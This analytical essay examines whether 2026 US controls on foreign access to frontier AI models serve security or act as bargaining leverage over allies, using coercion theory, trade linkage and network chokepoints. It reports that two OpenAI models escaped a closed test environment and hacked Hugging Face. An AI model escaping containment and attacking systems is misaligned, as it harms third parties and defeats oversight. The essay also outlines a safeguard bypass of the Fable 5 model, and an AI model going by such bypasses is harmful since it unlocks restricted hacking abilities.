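The philosopher Robert Nozick addressed this problem in his 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the university ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), he used the normal course of events as the baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes one of his cases, in which a drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but one day will sell it only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. This is a threat to withhold a regular customer's usual supply, but it would be an offer if made to a stranger.

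Some foreign members of Project Glasswing had access to a Mythos model before the June order, but many other foreign companies never did. If Washington asked both groups' governments for the same concession in return for access to Mythos 5, the proposal would, by Nozick's test, be a threat to the first group's governments and an offer to the second's.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this baseline too unstable. A second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), sets out his objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. That is a fair point about merchants, but a reviewing government isn't selling the model. The developer owns it and wants to sell it, the foreign bank wants to buy it, and the sale would go ahead without the government. It is therefore hard to see refusing clearance as a poorer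 offer. It would be different if officials were offering a classified tool of their own.

Sometimes the normal course of events is itself unjust. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for a task. Compared with the daily routine, this is an offer, but nobody should accept that routine as the standard, so Nozick used the moral baseline instead of the normal one. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer went further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, and held that several baselines are useful, depending on what the argument is about. That seems right for model review, because predicting whether B will give in requires knowing what B expected to have, while judging whether B has been wronged requires knowing what B was entitled to. A country may have no right to an American company's newest product but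 still have a right not to lose it over an unrelated tax.

Nozick also separated threats from warnings. Suppose a factory owner says the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if the owner would rather stay in business and plans the closure to sway the vote. It is a warning if a union would make the factory not worth running and the owner only wants the workers to know. The case is disputed when the owner would close a unionized factory anyway but announces it to influence the vote.

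Much of what a reviewing government tells its allies could fall into that disputed category. Suppose B is considering a law that would require developers to give its regulator a copy of their models' weights, and A's officials say they will stop clearing models for B if the law passes. They may fear that someone will steal the weights from the regulator, in which case they are doing what Oye called explaining. They may also dislike the law because it burdens A's companies. A security official and a trade negotiator could say the same thing for different reasons, and B would have no reliable way to tell which reason had decided the matter.

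### Evidence from farm trade

Linkage does seem to work in at least one area where governments resist making concessions. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, examined 267 cases in which the United States negotiated with Japan or the European Union over a farm product between 1970 and 1999. Farm lobbies in both places fought hard against imports, but major liberalisation was substantially more likely when negotiators tied agriculture to industrial goods in a single package that governments had to accept or reject as a whole. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, one such package, Japan gave up its ban on rice imports and the EU agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20%.

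Davis explains this through domestic politics. When carmakers know that their export deal will fail unless farmers give way, they lobby their government to overrule the farmers. If B's banks, hospitals and software companies knew that their access to a frontier model depended on B dropping a digital tax, they might similarly side with A and lobby their finance ministry to drop it.

Threats had much less consistent effects. In 1992 the United States threatened prohibitive duties on European wine and wheat products, and the EU compromised over its oilseed subsidies. But the EU did not yield to threats over hormone-treated beef or its preferential rules for banana imports. Japan refused to end its beef quota in 1984, although it depended heavily on American customers and Congress was growing more protectionist.

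Davis measured only formal packages and set aside informal links, such as a worry that a trade quarrel will spoil military cooperation, because they are present in nearly all negotiations and are hard to measure. A link between model clearance and a tax would probably be informal too, at least at first. It might then lack what made the farm packages work, because B's banks cannot lobby for a bargain they don't know about. In the published version, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), Davis adds that institutions make a link more credible. A public technology agreement covering models, chips and digital rules together would therefore work better than a private hint, but it would also be much harder to pass off as a safety measure.

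### Chokepoints and the exclusion of Iran's banks

Bargaining theory explains why a government would use a lever, but not how it came to have one. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) traced some of the most powerful levers to the shape of economic networks. Companies build networks to save money, and newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A government can use these hubs for coercion even if nobody designed them for that purpose.

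Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can exploit a network hub. It can gather information from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

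Both effects require a hub that is hard to avoid and a government with legal or physical jurisdiction over it. If the hubs are spread over several countries, those countries may have to cooperate. A government also needs domestic laws and agencies that can make a hub's operator hand over information or turn customers away. Some governments have the institutions to get information but not to exclude customers.

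The standard example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its data, and SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. American investigators could then trace payments around the world.

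The US and the EU later used SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions relied on SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the system to finance its nuclear weapons programme. In February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT itself. The EU had its own worries about the programme. In March it banned financial messaging services for the targeted institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them. In the negotiations for the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made ending the ban a top priority, and the deal provided for it.

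This shows that a government can use a private company's service to put pressure on another state, then trade relief for concessions. But the concessions concerned Iran's nuclear programme, which was the main reason for the exclusion. The case is much better evidence that chokepoints give governments bargaining power than that governments will use it for unrelated demands, such as a tax cut.

What happened next is more relevant to America's allies, because Washington pressed companies in their countries to stop business that their own governments wanted to continue. When President Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018, many of the renewed penalties applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in the United States. European governments objected, and France's finance minister said that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". SWIFT nevertheless removed key Iranian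 institutions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies and data centres, and US intelligence agencies made full use of this to collect information. But the US government largely refrained from using those companies to shut countries out. It lacked the legal tools to compel them, and several administrations believed an open internet was good for American business and for democracy.

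### Does model review fit the theory?

Before June 2026, American AI models were more like the internet than like SWIFT. The government could examine them by agreement, and developers sold most of them widely abroad. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed that the government could also block foreigners from using them. Lawyers dispute whether the department had the authority, but both Anthropic and OpenAI did what officials wanted. In the theory's terms, Washington now has an institution that works as a chokepoint, unless a court or Congress takes it away.

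Washington has clearer jurisdiction over frontier AI companies than it had over SWIFT. SWIFT was in Belgium, so Washington might have struggled to act against it in 2012 if Europe had firmly opposed the move. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that can withdraw a model without any allied government's agreement, and Lutnick's June letter threatened criminal penalties.

A frontier model is much less clearly a hub. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its usual way of sending instructions to thousands of other banks, while a bank that changes its AI model can still deal with all of them, though it may get worse results and have to rebuild some software. Farrell and Newman expect little of this kind of leverage in markets like oil, where buyers have many suppliers and there is no single point of control. Frontier models fall between SWIFT and oil, since only a few companies make them but customers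 gain little from using the same one as everybody else. Much of Washington's power here is what Farrell and Newman would call bilateral dependence, which lasts only while the other country lacks a substitute.

Cybersecurity may be an exception. Banks and hospitals around the world run much of the same software. If American organisations get a model that finds a flaw in it, they can repair their systems first, while those elsewhere stay exposed to any attacker who finds the same flaw. A second-best model might not find it in time. But the weaker models that Anthropic tried after the June order found the same flaws as Fable 5, so the best model's advantage can be smaller than its reputation suggests.

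Review also has a panopticon effect, but a weaker one than SWIFT's. Treasury investigators could use SWIFT data to see payments between third countries, whereas model testers mostly see the model and not what foreign customers do with it. Anthropic's June promise to report malicious activity may still give officials some information about users.

What testers learn could still help a negotiator. American officials know how capable the next model is before most allied governments do. In the worked example, A would know that access is worth 10, while B would have to guess. B would be at less of a disadvantage if its own testers had early access. The White House's September request to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished would therefore have weakened Britain's position in any bargaining.

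### From pressure on companies to pressure on governments

Writers who apply these ideas to AI have mostly focused on companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) uses Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect to describe how the second Trump administration governs by controlling access to important nodes so that it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The article describes Executive Order 14409 as an example of the same method. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may keep their privileged access, so a model might never reach the general public. Leading developers could be happy with this, because a closed circle of partners protects them from competitors.

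The article also compares the order to the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal funding if they accepted obligations on a wide range of issues. The compact supports the lever view because it suggests that the administration is willing to trade access to one thing for commitments on many others. But universities depended on the federal government for grants and visas, and no foreign government depends on it in quite the same way.

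A month before the order, Loesel (2026) predicted in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that a government able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, expected the conditions to change over time. Officials might begin by asking for proof that a model will not help build cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

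China's experience shows that review conditions can expand from safety to politics. It is weaker evidence about foreign policy, since Loesel describes Chinese regulators controlling what their own citizens read. Still, a reviewer who can impose a political condition on a company could just as easily impose one on a foreign government, unless the published rules prevent it.

The American rules do little to prevent officials from using review as a bargaining lever. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in late June that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. A company that doesn't know the standard can't show that it has met it, so it has a reason to please officials in other ways. An allied government waiting for access would be in the same position.

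RUSI adds that developers without a shared standard must each negotiate alone, which makes them easier to pressure. It regards "trusted partner" as a political designation used in place of a technical one. The argument about negotiating alone also applies fairly well to governments. EU members negotiate trade together but guard national control over security, and Washington could offer early access to one member government and not another. A government that had just received a model would have less reason to join a protest.

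In other respects, companies are a poor guide to how governments would behave. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and was losing sales every day its models were off, and the security commitments it made in June were close to its existing practices. A foreign government is not subject to American criminal law, can retaliate with its own tariffs, and has to explain any concession to its voters. Pressure that made a developer give way in two weeks might win no concessions from France or Japan, or might only anger them.

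But Washington needs power over developers before it can use access against anyone else, and the events of 2026 leave little doubt that it has this power. It could also attach a trade demand to a clearance fairly easily, because the Commerce Department could do so without persuading another department to take part. Commerce issues export licences and houses CAISI, and Lutnick, who signed the June letters, helped negotiate tariff deals with Japan and other countries in 2025.

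Within the government, security agencies would be the most likely to resist using review this way. They would have good reason to object if trade officials wanted to give a model to a country with poor security because it had repealed a tax. They would have much less reason to object to keeping a safe country waiting, since the delay would not make their own work harder.

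## The view that the restrictions are security policy

Administration officials explain their conduct in 2026 on security grounds alone. They argue that a model that finds software flaws will help attackers as soon as they can use it, so the government should hold it back until the most important American systems are repaired. On this view, allies wait only because the United States looks after its own systems first, and officials want nothing from them in return.

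Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an official described a rule of this kind the day after the June order. The official said the administration did not regard models below the level of Mythos as national security threats, but that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration so it could make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports much the same reason for September's request about UK AISI.

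Stan, citing Politico, reports that the senior official who defended that request also said it applied "because they're American companies". This is not a security reason in itself. The official may have meant only that the US government can ask OpenAI to wait but cannot ask a Chinese developer to do so. But the remark could also mean that the models are a national asset that Americans should have first, and a government that believed this might be more willing to trade access to them.

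Lutnick's June letter was based on a different danger, espionage by foreign military intelligence, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), a Reuters story. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) added that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. How they came to suspect this is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

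The two dangers require different restrictions. If defenders need a head start, officials should delay the model for a while and then let everyone have it, but if the danger is spies, they should screen users for as long as the model is worth stealing.

Officials also say they tried to avoid the June order. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that they consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior official calling the order "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and had provided no details of the threat.

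Officially, developers take part voluntarily in the review of later releases. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," a White House official said in July, according to Quartz (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the June statement that models at Mythos level would need to go through the administration. It also poses a problem for the security case, because a government that believes a model is dangerous would not normally leave the decision to the company selling it. Defenders can reply that cooperation gives officials access to unreleased models and the developer's own experts, and that the government can still use export controls if a developer refuses. This policy is coherent, but the threat of export controls makes participation less than fully voluntary.

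### Why stagger access?

Suppose thousands of banks use a program with a flaw that nobody has noticed. Once a capable model is public, an attacker and a bank might both use it to find the flaw in an afternoon. The attacker can exploit the flaw that evening, while the bank has to wait for someone to write, test and install a repair. Giving defenders the model first is meant to give them time to finish the repair before attackers have the model.

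First, officials test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Trump's order allows them up to 30 days before other partners get access. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in industry wanted to cut to 14. The final number therefore looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then see roughly what the public will get, but the developer has little time left to fix any problems they find.

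Next, testers or trusted partners run the model on important software and privately warn the software's maintainers about flaws. The model may find possible flaws within hours, but people have to separate the real ones from false alarms. The clearinghouse in Trump's order is supposed to confirm flaws, stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans and decide which repairs come first. A few weeks seems plausible for this work.

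Patching takes longest. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix before publishing the details. Even that can be too short. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

Finally, officials and developers widen access, from operators of critical systems to other organisations and then to the public. They could do this over a few weeks while they watch for misuse.

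Without any overlap, these steps would take about half a year. The two public releases were held up for much less time. GPT-5.6 was delayed about two weeks, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Few American hospitals can have repaired much in that time. The delays gave officials a chance to test and strengthen safeguards, which is also a security purpose but does not require American systems to be repaired first. The patching argument fits Mythos 5 better, since that model has fewer safeguards and stayed restricted for longer.

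The argument also does not require the first defenders to be American. A software maker usually sends the same update to customers everywhere, so a hospital in Toronto benefits when an American partner finds a flaw in a product they both use. This is a fair reply to allies who fear being left exposed. However, shared updates do not protect a payment system that a German bank's own engineers wrote. No American partner will scan that system, so the bank needs access to the model itself.

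### The bypass behind the June order

A technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted the June order. Officials have not published a technical account of it. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

In its later account, Anthropic distinguished a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of forbidden behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. The company had also built a safety margin into its filters by having them refuse many requests that were probably harmless, and it judged that Amazon's technique had unlocked only requests within that margin. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the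 government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

Officials thought the bypass was much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. If that is right, Anthropic's demonstration that weaker models could produce the same results matters less, because officials were worried about what else the technique could do. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. An official who had a day to decide about a three-day-old model that anyone could use could reasonably have assumed the worst.

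A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release several times and that the government did not object. If officials already had a policy of securing American systems first, that would have been the time to apply it. They can answer that they relied on the safeguards and changed their minds when the safeguards appeared to fail.

Anger may also have played a part. "They screwed us," an official said of Anthropic in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), adding that the company had released the model knowing a bypass was possible. A developer's attitude to warnings matters for security because officials depend on the developer to act quickly. But the customers who lost access, at home and abroad, had no influence over that attitude.

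### Support from outside the administration

Some people with no stake in defending the administration accept part of its case. The lawyers at Mayer Brown had doubts about the order's scope but did not dismiss the concern about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic itself wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, accepted that the technical case might be sound and said the problem was the lack of any trusted process for checking it.

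They do not endorse the order, but they make it easier to argue that any government would have acted. If Britain's or France's intelligence services warned that a new product could help people hack hospitals and banks, ministers would probably want it withdrawn before it was examined. Such a warning became more believable in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models over five days.

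The United States has also often given allies sensitive technology in tiers. Congress has barred exports of the F-22 fighter since the late 1990s, even to Japan, which wanted it, while the United States sells the F-35 to Japan and many other allies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, gave 18 close partners favoured access to advanced chips. Most other countries faced limits, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. So a government can keep its best technology from allies for years without demanding anything from them. The comparison is weaker for Fable 5 because the model was already on sale worldwide when the order came, and because the chip tiers were public, so every country could see where it stood.

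### Does a bar on all foreigners fit the risk?

Lutnick named Chinese and Russian military intelligence as the danger but barred every foreigner. Defenders can say that a narrower rule would have been easy to evade. Anthropic already prohibited access from China, so a Chinese agency would have to use a front company in Singapore or a stolen account in Germany, and a worldwide licence requirement covers both. But the order did not restrict American customers, so the agency could set up a front company in Delaware instead. Nor did the order restrict any American criminal who had learned Amazon's technique.

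A better defence is that officials first tried, early on 12 June, to get Anthropic to withdraw the model for everybody, which fits a fear about failed safeguards much better than a nationality rule does. When Anthropic did not agree, the Commerce Department could act the same day under export law, and the order applied to foreigners because that law does. This defence fits Rasser's diagnosis that officials use blunt tools because they have no proportionate ones. It also counts against the bargaining view, because an official who wanted leverage over allies would be unlikely to start by asking the company to cut off Americans.

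The bar on Anthropic's own foreign employees is harder to justify, because some of them probably worked on the safeguards that officials wanted improved. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, argues that foreign staff are an espionage risk and make up over half of the researchers at leading AI companies. But the institute concedes that the order covered only two named models. Foreign staff could still use anything newer, and a successor to Mythos reportedly finished training in late June without any controls. If officials were mainly worried about insiders, they left them free to use the more capable model.

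The restriction fits the risk least well for allied cyber defenders. Axios described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss" of the models. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Supporters of the restriction reply that Washington can vet American organisations faster because it already knows and regulates them. That is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few weeks. From 26 June, a French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 but a French bank could not, so the restriction now depended on the employer. Employers can be vetted, but France's cyber agency could help vet French banks, and the longer those banks wait, the less the difference in vetting speed explains the delay.

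### Why leave out open-weight models?

Officials limited their review framework to closed models in August, Axios reported, and specified that nothing in it restricts open models after release. This exemption is strange if the danger is a model that can find and exploit flaws. An open-weight model with the same abilities would be more dangerous because nobody could withdraw it or monitor its users.

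In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued that Trump's AI framework is for cooperation before release and was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Chinese developers would not volunteer, and Washington has other tools, including a trade blacklist called the Entity List.

That answer works well for Chinese models, but it does not explain the exemption for American ones. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, could submit them before release, the only time a review could prevent harm. Industrial policy may explain the exemption better. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Mitchell reported that Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump, Lutnick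 and the Treasury secretary the week before. Mitchell also reported that officials were considering whether to include open models later.

The exemption weakens the argument that the restrictions are security policy, but it doesn't support the argument that they are a bargaining tool. A government that wanted something from allies in return for access would not want them to have a free alternative, even a much weaker one.

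### What does the quick lifting of controls show?

Defenders can point out that officials said early on what would end the 18-day shutdown, so its short length need not mean, as a critic could claim, that the danger was never serious. On the first weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. Anthropic then trained a filter against the technique, CAISI tested it, and Lutnick lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back in every country at once, whereas a government bargaining with allies would have had a reason to make some of them wait.

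The fix did not address the danger described in Lutnick's letter, because a better filter on Fable 5 does not keep Chinese intelligence away from Mythos 5. Officials may have relied on Anthropic to choose the stronger model's users carefully, but Anthropic was already doing that before the order. Officials' quick decision to lift the restrictions is therefore good evidence that they cared about the bypass, but much weaker evidence that they were worried about espionage.

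### Telling security from bargaining

One test of the security view is whether officials treat equally capable models alike, and in June they largely did. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. Officials restricted both models, although OpenAI had no feud with the Pentagon comparable to Anthropic's. They made a request to OpenAI and issued a legal order to Anthropic, but they can point out that OpenAI agreed when asked.

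It would help to know how officials compared the models. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had judged all models by one standard, and what would justify lifting the controls. Answers with test results would support the security view more than further denials would, even if only allied cyber agencies saw them.

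Comparing how the restrictions affect different countries would be more revealing, but so far the June order and the return of Fable 5 have treated all foreigners alike. A better test will come when officials approve foreign organisations for the most capable models. If officials are guided by security, they should first approve organisations from countries with strong cyber agencies and few links to Chinese suppliers, whatever those countries' trade policies. Approvals should instead follow trade deals if officials are using access to bargain.

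Many close allies have both good security and a trade deal with Washington, so the countries to watch are those that do well on security but poorly on trade, or the reverse. Canada is one, since it shares intelligence with the United States as closely as almost any country and has fought with it over tariffs. If Canadian banks waited while banks in a less secure country got access soon after a trade deal, that would be strong evidence against the security view, whereas putting Canadian banks among the first to get access would be strong evidence against the bargaining view.

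Who makes the decisions also matters. Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, assigns the design of the framework to the Treasury and to defence and homeland security agencies, in consultation with White House advisers and with Commerce through its standards agency. The US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements, is not on the list, though the order lets other agencies take part "as appropriate". Security concerns would give little reason to involve trade negotiators in choosing which foreign hospitals get a model.

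Finally, a restriction meant to give defenders a head start should be temporary. Once American operators have had time to patch their systems, officials can no longer cite patching as a reason to keep allied hospitals waiting. They would need to show that those hospitals pose some other risk.

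## The view that the lever is weak and drives allies away

People who hold this view accept that Washington can cut its allies off from American models, but they doubt that it would gain anything by doing so. They think an ally would refuse the demand and switch to the next best model. Its companies may not switch back, and the ally would buy less from the United States afterwards.

### How substitutes change the bargain

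In the worked bargain between countries A and B, access to A's model was worth 10 units to B, and B would lose 4 units by repealing its digital tax. B did better to repeal the tax if it thought A was more than 40% likely to cut off access. That assumed B had no substitute for the model. If other models could supply 7 of the 10 units, B would lose at most 3 by refusing and 4 by complying, so it would refuse even if it were certain that A would carry out the threat.

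When a threat fails, A also loses the 2 units it gained from B's access, counting the developer's sales. If B's banks then rebuild their software around a foreign model, A loses their business in later years too.

A would still have some leverage if B had substitutes. B would give up something worth less than 3 to it, so A could ask B to halve the tax instead of repealing it. And if substitutes supplied only 5 units, B would lose 5 by refusing and would again have to guess whether A would carry out its threat. The argument therefore depends on how much of a frontier model's value an ally could get elsewhere.

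### The cost to American exporters

One early objection came from Trump's own circle. In late June, after the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, Trump's former AI and crypto czar David Sacks wrote on X that Trump had chosen a year earlier to win the AI race through innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios reported the post in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Two weeks earlier, Sacks had been explaining the administration's hopes for a quick return of Fable 5.

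Sacks was worried about China and did not mention pressure on allies, but the same reasoning applies there too. A government that withholds a model to coerce an ally also gives the makers of rival models time to catch up, and the threat weakens as they do.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan sets out to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, and officials had built a programme to export the "full AI technology stack". In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Kerry (2026) argued that the June order had "set fire" to that strategy, because foreign governments would not build on technology that Washington might switch off. Diplomats had already complained to Kerry that Project Glasswing was at first open only to American participants.

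The June order distinguished between Americans and foreigners, and Kerry expected a reaction similar to the one in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. That year the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the PRISM programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for alternatives, Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a "European internet", and the EU's top court later struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

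The Snowden affair supports only half of this argument, because it caused lasting distrust but most customers stayed. Thirteen years later, the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) described Europe as still "heavily dependent" on outside suppliers for core digital technologies. European anger at Washington has not reliably predicted what European companies buy, probably because the people who are angry are rarely the ones choosing the software.

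### Did substitutes end the June controls?

The June controls lasted 18 days. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Foreign Policy in Focus), argued that they were hard to sustain while comparable models remained on sale. The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts when UK AISI tested it. An earlier Mythos model had completed the attack more often, but Cody thought the two models were close enough that the order did little for security and mainly helped OpenAI.

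But GPT-5.5 is also American, so Washington could have restricted it too, and by the end of June it had asked OpenAI to limit its next model. A French bank can switch from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 if Washington's dispute is with one developer, but switching doesn't help if the dispute is with France, because Washington could restrict both models. In early July, a European Commission spokesperson told Axios that the EU was still hoping to get Mythos and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, so its substitute was also an American model.

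Cody also pointed to earlier export controls. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, then gave up most of that policy because it could not stop published mathematics from spreading. In 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, tried to control intrusion software, but the controls covered so much legitimate security testing that the US Commerce Department withdrew its own draft rule. Controls on chipmaking equipment have worked better. Cody's explanation was that chips and the machines that make them are physical and come from a few factories, whereas a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds.

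This view holds for open-weight models but not for the ones Washington restricted. Customers of Mythos 5 never receive the model's weights, so the developer can cut off their access at any time. In that respect a hosted model is easier to withhold than a chip, which keeps working after the seller stops dealing with the buyer. Lutnick's stated reason for lifting the controls was Anthropic's security commitments, and nothing in the letter suggests that the supply of substitutes influenced the decision.

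### How far behind are the substitutes?

An ally that wants to be safe from American pressure needs a model that Washington can't withdraw, either a foreign one or an open-weight one it has already downloaded. The best of these are Chinese. Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by counting the months since a closed model first reached the same score.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that, in general ability, open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models as of 17 June, when Fable 5 was switched off. The best open-weight model then, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a widely used index, against 60 for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model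 that was only 3.4 months older.

Testers at CAISI, a US government body, found larger gaps. They put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models across tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some of those tests were private, which matters because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are the closer guide to how a model would perform in an ally's hospitals.

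The cyber figures matter more for the models that Washington has restricted. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure from Epoch AI for GLM-5.3. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model, whose weights had been public since November, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

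| Tester | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 4 months at release, 5 when the weights came out |

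Press reports have sometimes put the gap much lower. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, largely because it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in tests of building web pages. In June, Axios also reported that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. But when government testers at UK AISI and CAISI jointly gave Kimi K3 a test based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it trailed the leading US models "by a wide margin", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rested on that one test, but a model can be good at building web pages and much worse at breaking into software.

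For a bank in an allied country that wants help with writing code or answering customers, a lag of about five months would probably still leave well over 7 of the 10 units. The substitute is also cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Finding software flaws is different, because a few months can separate a model that always succeeds from one that never does. UK AISI's hardest simulated network has stronger defences than the others and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released to the public in July, failed every time. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 broke into it either. A national cyber agency limited to open-weight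 models might therefore get only 2 or 3 of the 10 units in a period of fast progress, and its country would again have to take a threat seriously.

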